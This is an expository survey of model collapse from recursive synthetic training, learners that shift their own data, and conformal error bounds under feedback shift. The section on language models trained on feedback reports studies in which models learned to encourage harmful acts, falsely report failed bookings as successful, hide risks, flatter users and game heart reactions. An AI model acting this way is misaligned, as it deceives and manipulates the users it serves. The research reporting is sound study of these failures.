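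The samples' average squared distance from the true mean has expectation σ². But the fitted variance uses distances from the sample mean, whose expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/100. This lowers the expected fitted variance by the same amount, to 0.99σ². Each later generation lowers the expected variance by another 1%. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 of the original, a loss of about 63%. A typical run loses more, about 87%, because a few runs that keep most of their variance pull the average up.

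As the fitted variance shrinks, the fitted mean drifts. After t generations, its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²(1 − 0.99ᵗ), exactly the expected loss of variance. Over many repetitions of the experiment, a point from generation 100 therefore has the same mean and variance as a real one. Within a single run, however, the points cluster around a centre typically about 0.8σ from the true mean. Their shared history makes them dependent, like repeated reports of a single coin toss. Given the previous fit, they are i.i.d., so the standard guarantees apply to them, but only as a sample from the previous model.

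Suppose instead that each generation adds its 100 points to a pool with all the earlier data and fits the whole pool. Batch t makes up 1/t of the pool, so it moves the pool's mean by 1/t of the gap between the batch's average and the old mean. The expected square of that gap is V/100, where V is the current fitted variance, so the expected squared movement is V/(100t²). The expected variance falls by the same amount, which means generation t multiplies it by 1 − 1/(100t²). The product of these factors stays above 0.983 however many generations there are, so the total expected loss never exceeds about 1.6%. The first fit, to real data, accounts for 1 percentage point of that loss.

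The same calculation covers other ways of assembling the data:

| Data for the fit at generation t | Variance lost after 100 generations | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points from the latest model | 63% | 100% |
| 99 points from the latest model, 1 fresh real point | 32% | 34% |
| 100t points from the latest model | 5.1% | 100% |
| 90 points from the latest model, 10 fresh real points | 5.0% | 5.0% |
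| All earlier data, 100t points | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The share of real data does not determine the outcome. At generation 100 the pool is 1% real, the same share as in the sample with one fresh real point, but it still contains 100 real points. Most of the drop in loss from 63% to 1.6% comes from the larger samples, since training on 100t points from the latest model alone reduces the loss to 5.1%. Using 100t² points from the latest model would match the pool's loss without any old data, but would require a million points at generation 100.

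Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, proved a related theorem for the case where each generation's data replace the previous generation's. They divide by 99 instead of 100 when estimating the variance, so the expected value of the estimate stays at σ². The variance still shrinks to zero with probability 1, and the expected error grows without limit. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the error grows because the mean wanders, not because the variance vanishes.

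Rare events disappear much sooner than variance does. Shumailov and colleagues also consider a model that copies the frequencies in its sample, so anything missing from one sample can never return. They prove that such a model eventually produces only one outcome. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the expected number of generations until then is proportional to the sample size times the entropy of the original distribution. For a corpus of a million words, that is millions of generations. But a word expected to occur ten times in that corpus has about an 82% chance of vanishing within 100 generations. Real language models can give some probability to words absent from their training data, so this example overstates their losses.

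### The experiments of 2024

Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, using Wikipedia articles. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the log loss per token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then prompted the model with each block of 64 tokens to generate the next 64, and used these continuations as the next generation's training set, equal in size to the original.

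The paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" when no real data was used after the first generation. Schaeffer and colleagues read the curves in an earlier version as showing perplexity levelling off at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original data, performance deteriorated only slightly. Later generations produced more text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. By generation 9, the model responded to a prompt about church towers with a list of jackrabbits of various colours.

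Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that the original data remains available after a model is trained. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of children's stories with 470 million tokens. Each model generated a dataset of the same size, which either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. The table gives the log loss on held-out stories.

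| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 4, accumulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| The same, with less random sampling | 1.82 | 5.82 | 1.75 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

Under replacement, the loss rose from the first model's level to 2.91 by generation 10. Accumulation lowered the loss slightly, but this isn't evidence that the models learned anything from their own stories, because larger datasets also meant more training steps. On a fifth of the data, accumulation lowered the loss by 0.28 when the models made one pass through their data, but by only 0.12 when they made three.

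Gerstgrasser and colleagues also let the synthetic dataset grow while still discarding all older data. The loss at generation 4 was 2.18, so larger samples removed less than half of the damage. In the Gaussian example they removed most of it, because a Gaussian fitted to Gaussian data has only sampling errors. Language models also make errors due to limited capacity and imperfect training, which training on more of their own output does not correct.

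The theory in the reply covers linear regression in which each model generates the labels used to train the next. If each generation's data replace the previous generation's, the error after n generations is n times that of the first model. If the data accumulate instead, the factor is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6 ≈ 1.64. After 100 generations, the error is therefore 100 times the first model's if data are replaced and 1.63 times if they accumulate. Dey and Donoho (2024) extended this bound beyond linear regression in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*.

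A model can lose detail even when its error is bounded. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that an image model trained on an accumulating set of face pictures kept the main differences between faces, such as gender, but stopped generating glasses and accessories. Its test error also rose slowly throughout.

### How much real data is enough?

Part of the dispute was over the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, shrinking variance and the loss of rare cases. In one earlier experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The original paper called this collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse.

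Schaeffer and colleagues consider accumulation the realistic case. They expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they expect models to lose rare cases, at an unknown rate. Average error weights each case by how often it occurs, so it is a poor measure of that loss.

Theorems about mixtures of real and synthetic data also differ. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound under which the synthetic data must be exponentially smaller than the real data to keep the model close to the original. Dohmatob and colleagues, whose work Schaeffer and colleagues discuss, concluded that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. The theorem by Dohmatob and colleagues covers a single round of training in which some labels come from a source that is wrong in a fixed way. For example, if 1% of a sample has a mean that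 is off by one standard deviation, the overall average is off by 0.01 standard deviations however large the sample grows. Beyond about 10,000 points, this error is larger than the sampling error, so adding more data of the same mixture hardly helps.

When the synthetic data come from a model close to the truth, much less real data can be enough. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) studies maximum likelihood on accumulating data, with n real examples and n more from each new model. With probability at least 1 − δ, the parameters after T generations are within order √(ln(d/δ)/n) of the true ones, where d is the number of parameters. This bound does not depend on T, although it requires n to exceed a power of log T. The bound can therefore hold even as the share of real data, about 1/T, shrinks to zero.

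The proof follows the Gaussian calculation. Each new batch shifts the parameters by roughly 1/t of its own sampling error. These errors form a martingale difference sequence, so their variances add up to at most π²/6 times the variance of one batch. The argument needs three main conditions:

- Small changes in the parameters change the log-probabilities smoothly.
- All models in the family give positive probability to the same outcomes.
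- Every change of parameters near the truth has a detectable effect on the data.

Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly satisfy these conditions, at least approximately. The last condition is doubtful for very large networks, whose parameters can usually change in many directions with almost no effect on the output.

Accumulating data does not by itself guarantee that a model avoids collapse. Barzilai and Shamir construct a family of distributions where maximum likelihood learns well from real data but can fail one generation later. The real data are uniform between 0 and 1. The family also allows a little probability between 2 and 3, part of it in a spike that becomes extremely narrow as its weight increases. The first fit is nearly perfect but gives the interval between 2 and 3 a probability of order 1/n. About one time in five, at least one of the n synthetic points lands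 there. The next fit then places a heavy, narrow spike on that point, because this makes the data far more probable, and ends up far from the true distribution. The example is artificial, and Barzilai and Shamir doubt that a smooth family could behave this way. It does show that the description of accumulation as asymptotically stable in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) also needs a condition on the model.

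Stability also does not make the synthetic data useful. In the regression example, training on the accumulated data can raise the error by up to 64% over training on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism and proposes giving real and synthetic data different weights.

### Errors that always point the same way

The factor of π²/6 depends on sampling errors partly cancelling. A systematic error has the same sign in every generation, so its effects add up as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

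*Temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, introduces such an error. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If one of two possible outcomes has probability 60%, it comes up 69% of the time at τ = 0.5. If each batch is added to all the earlier data, that outcome's expected share of the pool rises to about 65% with the second batch and 84% with the tenth. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proves that any temperature other than 1 eventually makes such a loop degenerate, unless enough outside data enter at each step. Temperatures below 1 lead to a few outputs, and temperatures above 1 lead to a uniform distribution over many. The proof describes the limit, however, and in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment, four generations of accumulation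 at temperature 0.3 did not raise the loss.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) shows how outside data keep a systematic error bounded. In its example, a dataset contains indistinguishable pictures of health workers, two-thirds labeled "nurse" and the rest "doctor". A classifier that always gives the most probable label calls everyone a nurse. If the dataset is doubled by adding pictures with that classifier's labels, the share of nurses rises to 83%. A model that draws labels at random in the observed proportions keeps the share at 67%, but it is less accurate. Its labels are right 56% of the time, compared with 67% for the most probable label.

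Taori and Hashimoto call a learning algorithm *uniformly faithful* with error δ if, for every labelling of the inputs, a chosen statistic of its predictions is expected to differ by at most δ from the same statistic in its training data. The statistic might be the share of women whom the model labels as nurses. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If b is the long-run difference between the model's statistic and that of human labels, the training data differ by kb/(m + k), because only the model's share of them is off. The model adds at most δ, so b ≤ kb/(m + k) + δ, which gives

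b ≤ δ(m + k)/m.

With δ = 1% and nine model labels for every human one, the difference never exceeds ten percentage points. Without human labels, there is no bound. The theorem assumes that the inputs keep the same distribution and that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

In their experiments, feedback remained stable for a simple image classifier but rapidly increased gender bias in a system that labelled the roles of people in pictures. For text, toxicity and repetition grew much more under *beam search*, which looks for the most probable continuation, than under random sampling. Classifiers that fit their training data perfectly can behave like samplers even though they always give the most probable label, and deliberately overfitting the language model made beam search considerably more stable. Shumailov and colleagues generated their training text with beam search, so their results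 combine the systematic error of beam search with the loss of information from finite samples.

### Synthetic data with an outside check

Shumailov and colleagues' warning concerns *indiscriminate* use, where output enters the training set regardless of quality. A company that generates data on purpose can keep a model's output out of its own training data, or add information to that output. For example, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, but the small models trained on those stories do not supply training data to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from one another. In these networks, a model can train entirely on synthetic data without collapsing if its sources are stable, but it collapses if a chain of training data connects it to a model that receives nothing from a stable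 source.

Checking the outputs can even improve the data. Suppose a model solves 70% of its exercises correctly, and a test accepts 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted solutions, 0.63/(0.63 + 0.03) ≈ 95% are correct. If the next model, trained on the accepted solutions, also gets 95% right, another round of testing raises the figure to over 99%. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct solution by 0.9/0.1 = 9. The improvement comes entirely from the test accepting correct solutions more often than wrong ones; if it accepted both equally often, the odds would stay the same. Barzilai and Shamir cite three papers that found that even minimal feedback of this kind can substantially reduce the risk of collapse. In on-policy distillation, the teacher's probabilities have a similar role.

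The check has to be independent of the model's own errors, as a proof checker or the result of running a program is. It also protects only the properties it measures. If 2% of the original solutions are wrong in a way that the test always accepts, their ratio to correct solutions grows by a factor of 1/0.9 each round, from about 3% to 8% after ten rounds. And if there are several correct methods, the rare ones can still disappear through sampling, because the test checks only correctness.

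## Does a learner have an incentive to shift its own data?

A lender that charges more when it predicts a high risk can cause its borrowers to default, and a language model can narrow the text on which its successor trains. In both examples, training fitted a model to the changed data but did not select the model for its effect on future data. Some training methods do select models for that effect, and they can reward a model for making its users easier to predict.

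### Two terms in the gradient

A model's parameters θ affect its performative risk in two ways, through the loss on each example and through the distribution D(θ) that produces the examples. Write p(z; θ) for the probability density of an example z under D(θ). By the product rule, the gradient of the risk (its slope in θ) is

∇PR(θ) = ∫ ∇ℓ(z; θ)·p(z; θ) dz + ∫ ℓ(z; θ)·∇p(z; θ) dz.

The first term is the change in the loss on fixed data. The second is the change in the data, weighted by the loss on each example. A learner that uses gradient descent on the second term makes high-loss examples rarer.

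Ordinary supervised training averages ∇ℓ over a batch of examples, which estimates only the first term. The batch contains no information about the examples another model would have received. In the biased-coin example, the first term is zero at the stable model, but the second still favours more extreme predictions.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, give an example that can be read as a seller offering q units at a price of 0.5 − q. The loss is the negative of the revenue, −q(0.5 − q). With the price held fixed, the slope of the loss in q is −(0.5 − q), so a seller who follows only this term keeps adding units until q = 0.5, where the price and the revenue are both zero. The full slope has a second term, q, because each extra unit lowers the price of all the others. The full slope is zero at q = 0.25, where the revenue is 0.0625.

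Izzo and colleagues estimate the second term by assuming that they know the form of the distribution, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and comparing recent deployments to see how the mean changes with θ. This requires at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which is impractical for a large neural network. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (2026) also estimates the two terms separately. These methods are designed to follow the second term, but a training method can also follow it unintentionally.

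### Training methods that can follow the second term

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy on the rewards that follow its actions. Since ∇p = p·∇log p, the second term equals the expectation of ℓ·∇log p(z; θ). If z is a run of several rounds, its probability is the product of the policy's probabilities for its actions and the probabilities of the world's responses. Only the policy's probabilities depend on θ, so the learner can compute ∇log p by summing gradients from its own policy. The algorithm REINFORCE uses this sum to make an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Training can therefore teach a system to change its users even if it has no model of them, as long as the reward for an action includes later rounds. A *myopic* learner counts only the current round's reward, which is meant to exclude effects on later data.

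Selection among deployed models can have the same effect. Suppose a company gives two models to separate groups of users and keeps the one with the lower loss. It is comparing their performative risks, which include both terms, even if each model came from ordinary supervised training. If one model did better because unpredictable users left, their departure counts as an improvement. This can only happen if the trial lasts long enough for users to leave or change.

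*Meta-learning* repeats such comparisons automatically. An inner loop trains models in the usual way, and an outer loop adjusts or selects them based on their results.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for distribution shift that an agent causes. Its definition does not require the algorithm to benefit from the shift. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) later described such systems as altering their data "in pursuit of reward", which makes an incentive part of the definition.

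Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. The incentive is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For example, a news service scored on predicting clicks has an incentive to drive away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. A myopic algorithm may hide that incentive, and adding an outer loop may reveal it.

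"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" introduces two small environments, called unit tests, to find out which algorithms reveal a learner's incentive to shift its own data. In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both have mean zero, so 0 is the best prediction for each within a round. If the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the first number, the second has no variance in the next round. Suppose both variances are otherwise 1. Predicting 0 for both numbers gives an expected squared error of 2 per round, while always predicting just over 0.5 for the first and 0 for the second gives about 1.25. Gradient descent on each round's loss still pulls the first prediction back to 0, because the benefit comes a round later.

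The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous action, much like the game that illustrated policy regret.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting raises the learner's reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. The intended learner here maximises only the current reward, so cooperation counts as a failure because it means the learner has given up reward now to improve its own later situation.

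Without meta-learning, gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training* (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, learners often failed, although the reward and the inner learning algorithm had not changed.

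PBT caused failures even when it scored learners on a single round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round. After the first round, constant cooperators earn 0 and constant defectors earn −0.5, so PBT copies the cooperators. A second outer loop, which used REINFORCE on the total reward of the last T rounds, produced cooperation only when T was greater than 1. Either a long horizon or a correlation between a learner's current policy and its current situation can therefore reveal the incentive.

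Even without an outer loop, that correlation also affected *Q-learning*, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards. The tested version ignored future rewards and acted at random a tenth of the time. Whenever it switched to defecting, each defection after the first earned −0.5, which lowered its estimate of defection's value and could send it back to cooperating. It cooperated most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, but this required an unusual start, with a fixed first state and one artificial memory of a poorly rewarded defection. Without that start, it always learned to defect.

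The third environment simulates a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. One reader arrives in each round, and types with high loyalty arrive more often. A small neural network that is learning to predict clicks chooses the top article. The reader's loyalty then changes in proportion to their interest in that article, and their interest in its topic always rises.

Over 20 trials, population-based training (PBT) that selected for accuracy raised accuracy faster and also changed the mix of readers and their interests faster. Faster learning could explain part of that change, so Krueger and colleagues also compared recommenders with the same accuracy. Above 60% accuracy, those trained with PBT caused more change than the others, and at low accuracy they caused less. The simulation is built so that readers change under every training method, so the experiment only shows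 that selection can increase the change. The result also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than their interests did.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment in every round. A learner that sacrifices reward then benefits whichever learner gets that copy next, so selection no longer favours the sacrifice. Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level without meta-learning, and Q-learning no longer settled on cooperation in any run. But with populations of ten and replacement after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

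In the news simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on the shift under PBT, and it made learning worse without PBT. The researchers think the method does not suit this environment, because the copies of the environment diverge and the best prediction in one may be wrong in another. The method also assumes that the copies do not influence one another, which is doubtful when real readers share articles.

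### Language models trained on feedback

The learners in the 2020 experiments had one or two parameters in the unit tests and a single hidden layer in the news simulation. Later experiments trained language models on approval from users. Approval can rise because the model changes its users, or because it learns to produce things that users already approve of but should not. The data shift only if the users or the inputs change.

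*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes repeatedly training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy setting, users describe a temptation, such as drug use, and approve of replies that encourage it, and the model learned to give such replies. Each conversation ended after one reply, so the reply could not change any later rating, and the model exploited a flawed reward without shifting its data.

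In a booking setting, the model learned to report success when its booking tool had failed, because users could not see the error. When another model filtered harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. This is closer to shifting its own data, because the model now influences the user's decision instead of hiding a fact.

A third setting contains a clear shift. The user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and then either tries it or doesn't before rating the rest of the conversation. Simulated users who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the model learned to leave out the risks, and many more users tried it. The model changed its users' behaviour and, through that, its own feedback. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic.

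They also reduced the share of users in the therapy setting who would approve of harmful replies to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users from cues about their character and gave the others appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or agree. In exploratory runs with up to ten steps per conversation, harmful behaviour did not increase significantly over runs with one or two. Training was unstable at that length, so these runs are only weak evidence against the expectation that longer horizons strengthen the incentive.

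*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes a model that Meta trained to earn heart reactions, which users give to about one message in a thousand. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version received 28% more hearts than the baseline. It was also more cheerful, scored about 16% lower on helpfulness, and used "bye" in 2.8% of responses, up from 0.72%. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so the model had learned to exploit this proxy by saying goodbye, sometimes repeatedly. Early goodbyes could also change what users write next, but the test did not measure changes in the users.

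The researchers suggest using the predicted rate of hearts, along with other checks, to decide which models to release. They chose hearts partly because users who give more of them are more likely to return. They also mention *retention*, the rate at which users return, as a possible future target. A company that selected models by retention would be directly selecting them for their effect on which users remain in the data.

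OpenAI had a related problem in April 2025, when it released an update of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to launch. Approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused the sycophancy, so the case does not isolate the effect of feedback. It also includes no measurement of whether users changed.

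OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. This could penalise flattery that users later regret. However, a long-term measure also includes the effects of changing what satisfies users, which a rating of a single reply mostly leaves out.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models of about eight billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Harmful content, such as false product claims and disinformation, increased in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and measure. For Qwen3-8B, the share of social media posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while for Llama-3.1-8B it fell. The audience consisted of 20 personas with fixed preferences, so the models learned to exploit the audience's judgement without altering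 it. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the improvement in its pitches was not limited to simulated customers.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provides evidence that such replies can change people. Participants considered a conflict between people and received a reply that either endorsed the user's actions or did not. The endorsing replies affected their judgement of who was right and made them less willing to repair the relationship. The experiment did not train a model to produce these effects. None of these studies followed real users through repeated rounds of training to see whether changes in the users raised the reward.

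### Teaching, treatment and manipulation

Some systems are supposed to shift their data. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that makes its own prediction false because it prompts the driver to brake. They distinguish good shifts from bad ones by whether they serve the system's goal. For a tutor or a medical treatment, changing the person is the goal, so training should account for that change.

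A reward can rise for good or bad reasons. A tutoring program scored on correct answers can raise its score by teaching, but also by setting easier questions or discouraging weak pupils until they leave. Approval from the person affected does not show that the reason was good. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that a recommender could replace a user's preferences entirely and still score well on engagement, as long as the user kept clicking.

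Users disagree about when affirming replies are harmful. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the user discussions it examined, such as the worry that ChatGPT would validate harmful thoughts. Other users defended affirming replies as an established psychotherapy technique, including one who wrote as a mental health professional.

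Krueger and colleagues prefer hiding the incentive from the learner to penalising changes in users, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Carroll and colleagues object that hiding the incentive is not enough, since myopic recommenders can also influence users in undesirable ways. They would estimate the changes and penalise them, which requires a standard for which changes are acceptable. Penalising a tutor for every departure from what the pupil would have learned anyway, for example, would discourage teaching.

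A third approach, from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), separates "delicate" parts of the situation from the rest. The learner trains as if some natural decision, instead of its own, had determined the delicate parts, so it gains nothing by influencing them. Context swapping is a special case. The designer of a tutoring program could treat a pupil's knowledge as open to influence and the pupil's trust in the program as delicate, but someone still has to decide which parts are delicate.

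### Measuring and penalising induced change

To measure how far a system has changed someone, we need to know how that person would have changed without it, which an experiment can estimate with a comparison group. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares conversations with a language model against static flip cards, which helps separate the effect of the conversation from that of reading fixed material. It records whether participants strengthen a belief, reverse one or act differently. Those who start out neutral or in agreement can count only towards strengthening, and those who start out opposed only towards reversal.

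Carroll and colleagues want an estimate before a recommender is deployed. They represent a user's preferences as a vector u and an item as a vector x, and they measure engagement by the product u·x. The penalty depends on the difference

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜ(safe)],

where uₜ is the user's preferences under the recommender and uₜ(safe) is a benchmark. The difference is large when the recommended items appeal to the user the system has shaped but would not have appealed to the user otherwise. One benchmark is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences that the same user would develop with random recommendations, which the researchers call natural.

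The test used simulated users whose choices are more predictable with some preferences than with others, so a recommender can gain by shifting users toward the more predictable preferences. The table shows total engagement under the users' actual preferences, then for the same items under each benchmark.

| Recommender | Actual preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
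| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning raised engagement by 31% over the myopic recommender, but its recommendations would hardly have appealed to the users as they were at the start. The myopic recommender moved users in the same direction, but less. The penalty removed most of the unwanted change and lowered engagement by 30% compared with unpenalised reinforcement learning.

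These figures rely on the simulated users' true preferences, which nobody can observe in real people. So Carroll and colleagues also trained a network to infer preferences from past recommendations and choices, and used it to predict how users would respond to a new recommender. Its estimates correctly ranked the penalised recommenders above the unpenalised ones, but understated the problem. For one unpenalised recommender, the true sum of the three measures was 3.36, while the estimate was 7.17.

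Applying the method to real users requires a sufficiently accurate model of how preferences lead to choices, and records from a variety of earlier recommenders to ensure overlap. The benchmark, a random feed, is also debatable because it influences people too. Carroll and colleagues use it as a practical substitute for a user who could consider all the available content and control how their preferences develop.

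## Can an agent bound its error rate while it changes its behaviour?

An agent's own part in a shift is easier to measure than a recommender's, whose designers can only estimate how users would have developed without it. If the agent draws its actions from explicit probabilities, it can compute how likely each action is under its old policy and under a new one. As long as the world responds to each action as before, these probabilities account for the whole shift. *Conformal prediction*, which puts error bounds on the output of any predictive model, can use them to give guarantees for data the agent selected.

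### Ninety-nine scores

Suppose a laboratory has a model that predicts a protein's brightness from its amino acid sequence. The laboratory wants a range around each prediction that misses the true brightness at most 10% of the time. In *split conformal prediction*, the laboratory holds back 99 measured proteins from training and scores each one, here by the distance between the prediction and the measurement. It then takes the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.3, the range for a new protein is the prediction plus or minus 0.3.

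The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration proteins and the new protein are exchangeable. The model does not depend on the calibration proteins, so all 100 scores are exchangeable too. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is at most 90, which has probability 90/100. In general, for n calibration scores and an error target α, the laboratory uses the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With a 10% target and fewer than nine scores, this rank exceeds n, so the range has to be infinite.

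The guarantee holds for any model, though a poor model gives wide ranges. The 90% coverage is an average over both calibration sets and new proteins. If the proteins are i.i.d., the true coverage varies between calibration sets of 99 with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, and it is below 90% for nearly half of them.

*Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where the laboratory uses the model to decide which protein to make next. Suppose the model overrates 5% of sequences by one unit and is accurate to within 0.3 on the rest. About five of the 99 scores will be near 1, so the 90th smallest will usually be 0.3 or less. But a search for the highest prediction can pick the overrated sequences, and the range then misses the true value every time. The rank argument fails because the search makes the new score more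 likely to rank high than low.

### Weighting the scores

The repair is simplest when the inputs shift from a distribution P to a known distribution Q that does not depend on the data, while the distribution of labels given inputs stays the same. Tibshirani and colleagues solved this case in 2019 with importance weights, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x).

Suppose we see all 100 proteins but do not know which one is new. If protein i is the new one, the probability of the data is Q(xᵢ) times the product of P(x) over the other 99, times the probabilities of the labels. This equals w(xᵢ) times a quantity that is the same for every i, so the probability that protein i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all 100 weights. The laboratory assigns each score this probability instead of 1/100, adds the probabilities from the lowest score up, and uses the first score at which the total reaches 90%. It does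 not know the new protein's score, so it treats that score as infinite.

For example, if a rare family makes up 10% of proteins under P and 90% under Q, each rare protein has a weight of 9 and each common one a weight of 1/9. If ten of the 99 calibration proteins are rare and the new one is too, each rare protein has 8.3% of the total weight. The new protein's share leaves only 1.7% of the permitted 10%, which is too little to exclude any rare calibration protein, so the range must be at least as wide as the largest of the ten rare scores. With seven rare calibration proteins, the new protein's share would be about 11%, which exceeds the permitted 10%, and the range would be infinite.

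### When the data determine the next input

Fannjiang and colleagues define *feedback covariate shift* as the case where Q depends on the training data. The training examples are i.i.d., and the algorithm uses them to choose a distribution for the next input. The distribution of labels given inputs does not change.

The method uses the same proteins for training and calibration. To weight protein i, the laboratory swaps it with the designed protein in the training set and refits the model. The weight is the probability that the design algorithm would propose protein i using the refitted model, divided by the protein's probability under P. The refit requires a label for the designed protein, so the laboratory repeats the calculation for every candidate brightness value and keeps the values whose scores pass the weighted test.

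This can take a lot of computing. One of the simulations, with 96 training proteins and 111 candidate values, would need 97 × 111 = 10,767 fits. Ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients, needs only 97 fits because each prediction changes linearly with the candidate value.

The laboratory can avoid the refitting by holding back a calibration set. Once it has trained the model, the design distribution is fixed, and the calibration proteins are independent of the designed protein. The weights for a known shift then apply, but the model has fewer proteins to train on.

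Both versions require overlap, meaning the design algorithm may not propose anything that was impossible under P. They also require the laboratory to know P and Q. In protein design, the laboratory often knows both, because it generated the first sequences by random substitutions and wrote the design algorithm. In the simulations, the algorithm proposed each of 8,192 fluorescent variants with probability proportional to e^(λ × predicted brightness). At the highest setting, λ = 6, it was about 400 times as likely to propose one variant as another whose predicted brightness was one unit lower. More aggressive design generally makes the weights less even and the ranges wider.

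### Any distribution, in principle

After the first designed protein, the laboratory retrains and designs another, so each input depends on all earlier rounds. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the method to this case. Let f be the joint probability density of the examples in a given order. If we know the set of examples but not their order, the probability that example i came last is

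(sum of f over all orders that end with i) / (sum of f over all orders).

Using these probabilities as weights gives valid coverage for every joint distribution that has a density. If the examples are exchangeable, f has the same value for every order of the examples, so each of the n + 1 examples gets weight 1/(n + 1), as in the original method.

Suppose an agent chooses its first measurement site, a or b, by tossing a fair coin. After measuring a, it would go to b with probability 0.9, and after measuring b, it would go to a with probability 0.3. If it has measured both sites, the probability that it measured b last is 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75%.

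The number of ways to order 100 examples has 158 digits. In the agent's situation, the probabilities of labels given inputs are the same in every order, so they cancel, leaving only the probabilities with which the agent chose its inputs. The agent can also approximate the weights by using only the choices from the last d rounds. With 32 initial examples and five later rounds, setting d = 2 reduces the calculation from about 52 million terms to 1,332.

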